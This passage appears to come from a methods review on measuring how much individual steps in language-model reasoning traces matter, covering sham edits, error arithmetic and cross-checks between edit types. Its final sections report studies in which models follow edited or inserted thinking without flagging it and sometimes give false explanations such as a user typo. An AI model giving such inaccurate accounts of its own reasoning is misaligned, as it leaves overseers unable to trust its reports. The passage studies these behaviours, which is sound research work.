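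Sham edits are harder to design for reasoning steps, because researchers must know a step is unimportant before measuring its importance. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) pairs deletions that leave a checkable gap in a derivation with deletions that don't. It uses 200 pairs per benchmark, matched by difficulty, position and length. The paired steps come from different questions, so matching can't remove every other difference between them, as the paper acknowledges. *StrictPRMBench* tests models that grade reasoning, so its results don't show which steps a reasoning model used.

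Deleting a sentence that repeats the question is a reasonable sham deletion, but it would probably underestimate the bias caused by the edit. Later lines rarely depend on such a sentence, so removing it probably leaves a less awkward join than removing a calculation would.

### Subtracting the effect of a sham

Suppose researchers delete a calculation from a trace, keep the later steps and force an answer. As a sham, they delete a sentence that repeats the question. They use 100 rollouts per condition (the results are invented):

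| Condition | Original answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 95% | 2.2 points |
| Repeated question deleted (sham) | 85% | 3.6 points |
| Calculation deleted | 60% | 4.9 points |

The standard error of a rate p from n rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Deleting the calculation lowers the rate by 35 points and the sham lowers it by 10, so the corrected effect is 25 points. The intact rate cancels out of this subtraction:

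(95 − 60) − (95 − 85) = 85 − 60 = 25 points

Standard error = √(3.6² + 4.9²) = 6.1 points

The 95 percent interval is therefore about 13 to 37 points. It accounts only for randomness in the rollouts, so a different sham could give a result outside it. Small sham effects are also easy to miss. If the sham had lowered the rate by 5 points instead of 10, the interval for its effect would have been about −2 to 12 points, which includes zero.

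The subtraction assumes that the awkward join costs 10 points whether or not the calculation is there. If it doesn't, the same measurements could come from very different situations:

| Cost of the join when the calculation is missing | Rate on a natural trace without the calculation | True importance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 25 points | 85% | 10 points | 25 points |
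| −10 points | 50% | 45 points | 25 points |

In the middle row, the model can handle an awkward join only if the calculation is available. In the last row, the gap leads the model to redo some of the work, which improves the answer.

The estimate also depends on whether the two effects add in percentage points or in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Researchers often analyse rates as log-odds because equal changes in percentage points mean different things near 50 and near 100 percent. If the effects add in log-odds, the rate on the natural trace would be about 83 percent, and the calculation's importance would be only 12 points.

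*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang et al., 2026) describes the same problem in tests of whether models can tell if a set of passages contains enough evidence to answer a question. For example, one passage might name a film's director and another give the director's birthplace. Changing the name in only the second passage breaks the chain of evidence. Changing it in both keeps the chain intact, so this serves as a sham edit. But researchers can't break the chain without editing something, so they can't check whether the effects of the edit and the broken chain are additive.

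Their results also show why a sham is worth including. A scorer that used only the probability of each passage on its own ranked the original set above the broken one 99.7 percent of the time. A method can therefore score almost perfectly on this test by detecting the edit.

Du could run all four combinations of adding evidence and deleting irrelevant passages, because the two operations are separate. In a smaller set of repeated runs, the average effect of making both changes was not clearly different from the sum of their separate effects. But in the main sample of 1,190 wrong answers, 89 became right only when Du made both changes, and 25 became right after either change alone. The first group raises the combined effect above the sum and the second lowers it, so they can partly cancel out in an average. For a reasoning step, a well-fitting infill can sometimes provide the missing combination.

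### Do different edits agree?

Researchers can also repeat a measurement with another kind of edit. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, did this for methods that pick out the most important words in a text. They keep the highest-scoring 20 percent of words, then either delete the others or replace them with words from other texts. They measure how much of the original prediction survives:

Share retained = (score with kept words − score with empty text) / (score with full text − score with empty text)

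In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text a score of 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, which retains 0.79 of the difference between those two scores. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them gives 0.61, which retains 0.39. They then repeat each test with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The chosen words do better than 92 percent of the random sets with deletion, but only 68 percent with replacement.

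Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English datasets. When they used attention weights to choose the words, deletion and replacement gave results on opposite sides of 55 percent, their threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of 28 comparisons. The largest disagreement was 44 percentage points, when Llama 3.2's chosen words beat 86.4 percent of random sets with deletion but only 42.6 percent with replacement. On the same dataset, the two results for Qwen 2.5 were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Most disagreements were much smaller, but researchers couldn't have known which results to trust without trying both edits.

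Some explanations also looked bad when compared with the random sets. In 18 of 56 deletion tests, the chosen words beat fewer than half of the random sets. Six of these results were between 47 and 50 percent, though, so they may not really be worse than random.

Basu and Chakraborty also applied random baselines to reasoning steps from ten models on six tasks. In 44 percent of cases, comparing against random steps changed the verdict given by the raw deletion score, and the raw score was nearly always more favourable. They attribute this difference to damage from the edit. But if every step in a trace matters, deleting random steps will also change the answer. Random baselines show whether the chosen steps matter more than others, but not whether a sham deletion has no effect.

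They call their extension of the method to reasoning steps preliminary. It deletes steps or keeps subsets of them but doesn't replace them with natural text, so it can't show whether the large differences between deletion and replacement also occur with steps.

Their follow-up, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deletes one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, this changed the answer 88 percent of the time when it labeled reviews as positive or negative. The paper takes this as evidence of genuine reasoning, but the edited inputs may often have failed to produce a usable answer. Shuffling the sentences changed the answer 91 percent of the time, and a single sentence led to the original answer in only 1.6 percent of cases, while random guessing between the two labels would match it about half the time. A sham edit could help check whether this happened.

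Similar results from different edits are most convincing when the edits are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. The four kinds of edit that Nikankin and colleagues tried mostly indicated that single steps had little effect, but all four left later copies of the step's result in place. A better check would compare deletion, which usually gives too low a score, with forced answers just before and after the step, which can give too high a score if later steps would have supplied the same information.

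### Asking the model whether its reasoning has changed

Napa and colleagues tested whether four open models could detect edits to a reasoning trace. Even with a warning, the models generally did only slightly better than guessing, so researchers can't rely on asking them. Without a warning, the models made no comment even when half the trace was missing or the whole trace came from another model.

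The models located a deleted step only a few percent of the time, but they located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases. The inserted sentence was about the Amazon rainforest, so it was easy to spot. When the researchers tested detection with an on-topic sentence that didn't follow from the text, accuracy fell well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Always answering "no" would have scored about 50 percent, so some responses may not have included a valid verdict.

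The models were about as good at detecting changes to another model's trace as to their own. This suggests that they detect general oddities and don't rely on familiarity with their own style. In one case, Kimi K2.5 detected a deletion because the trace assessed options A to G and then skipped to I.

Some frontier models detect insertions better in a different test. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to make trivial choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept only questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's thinking, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions and never flagged its own unaltered text. With the most effective prompting, it identified 95 percent of the insertions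 in its thinking.

These results aren't directly comparable to Napa and colleagues'. The inserted text contradicted a known preference, whereas a deletion may leave a sensible trace. The researchers also couldn't edit Claude's real reasoning, so they put the "thinking" in its visible response. Napa and colleagues couldn't test closed models, and newer models may be better at detecting edits.

A model can change its behaviour without reporting an edit. When Wang and colleagues altered Opus 4.5's thinking or an earlier turn, it returned to its usual preference without flagging the change in about a quarter of cases. When they altered the start of its answer, it more often flagged the change but still followed the inserted text. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it but barely affected whether they followed it. Inserting text that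 contradicted the model's preference had a much larger effect on whether it followed the text.

Cetoli found an even larger gap between models' behaviour and their reports. Depending on the model, 62 to 97 percent of replies became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the replacement word, but fewer than 0.1 percent of all replies mentioned that someone had replaced a word. Replies that mentioned a problem often gave a false explanation for it, such as a typo in the user's question.

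To report an edit, a model has to identify the oddity, attribute it to tampering and mention it. An edit can change what the model writes next even if the model does none of these things. A report also doesn't show that the edit changed the answer. In one trace, Kimi K2.5 flagged the rainforest sentence and still answered the question correctly.

### What a published score should state

A published importance score should include enough detail for readers to judge its likely bias:

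- the model version, prompt format and sampling settings
- how the researchers divided the traces, and which traces they excluded
- what replaced the step, whether the later steps stayed, and whether the model had to answer immediately
- which answer they counted, its rate in each condition, the number of rollouts and the uncertainty
- whether they remeasured the highest scores with new rollouts
- the surprisal just after the edit, compared with unedited traces
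- the effects of any sham edits, and the scale used to subtract them
- the result of at least one other kind of edit

For the invented calculation, the central part of such a report might read:

Deleting the calculation, keeping the later steps and forcing an answer lowered the rate of the original answer from 95 to 60 percent, with 100 rollouts per condition. Deleting a repetition of the question lowered it from 95 to 85 percent. If the effects of the edit and the lost content add in percentage points, we estimate the calculation's direct effect at 25 points (95 percent interval 13 to 37). If they add in log-odds, we estimate it at about 12 points.
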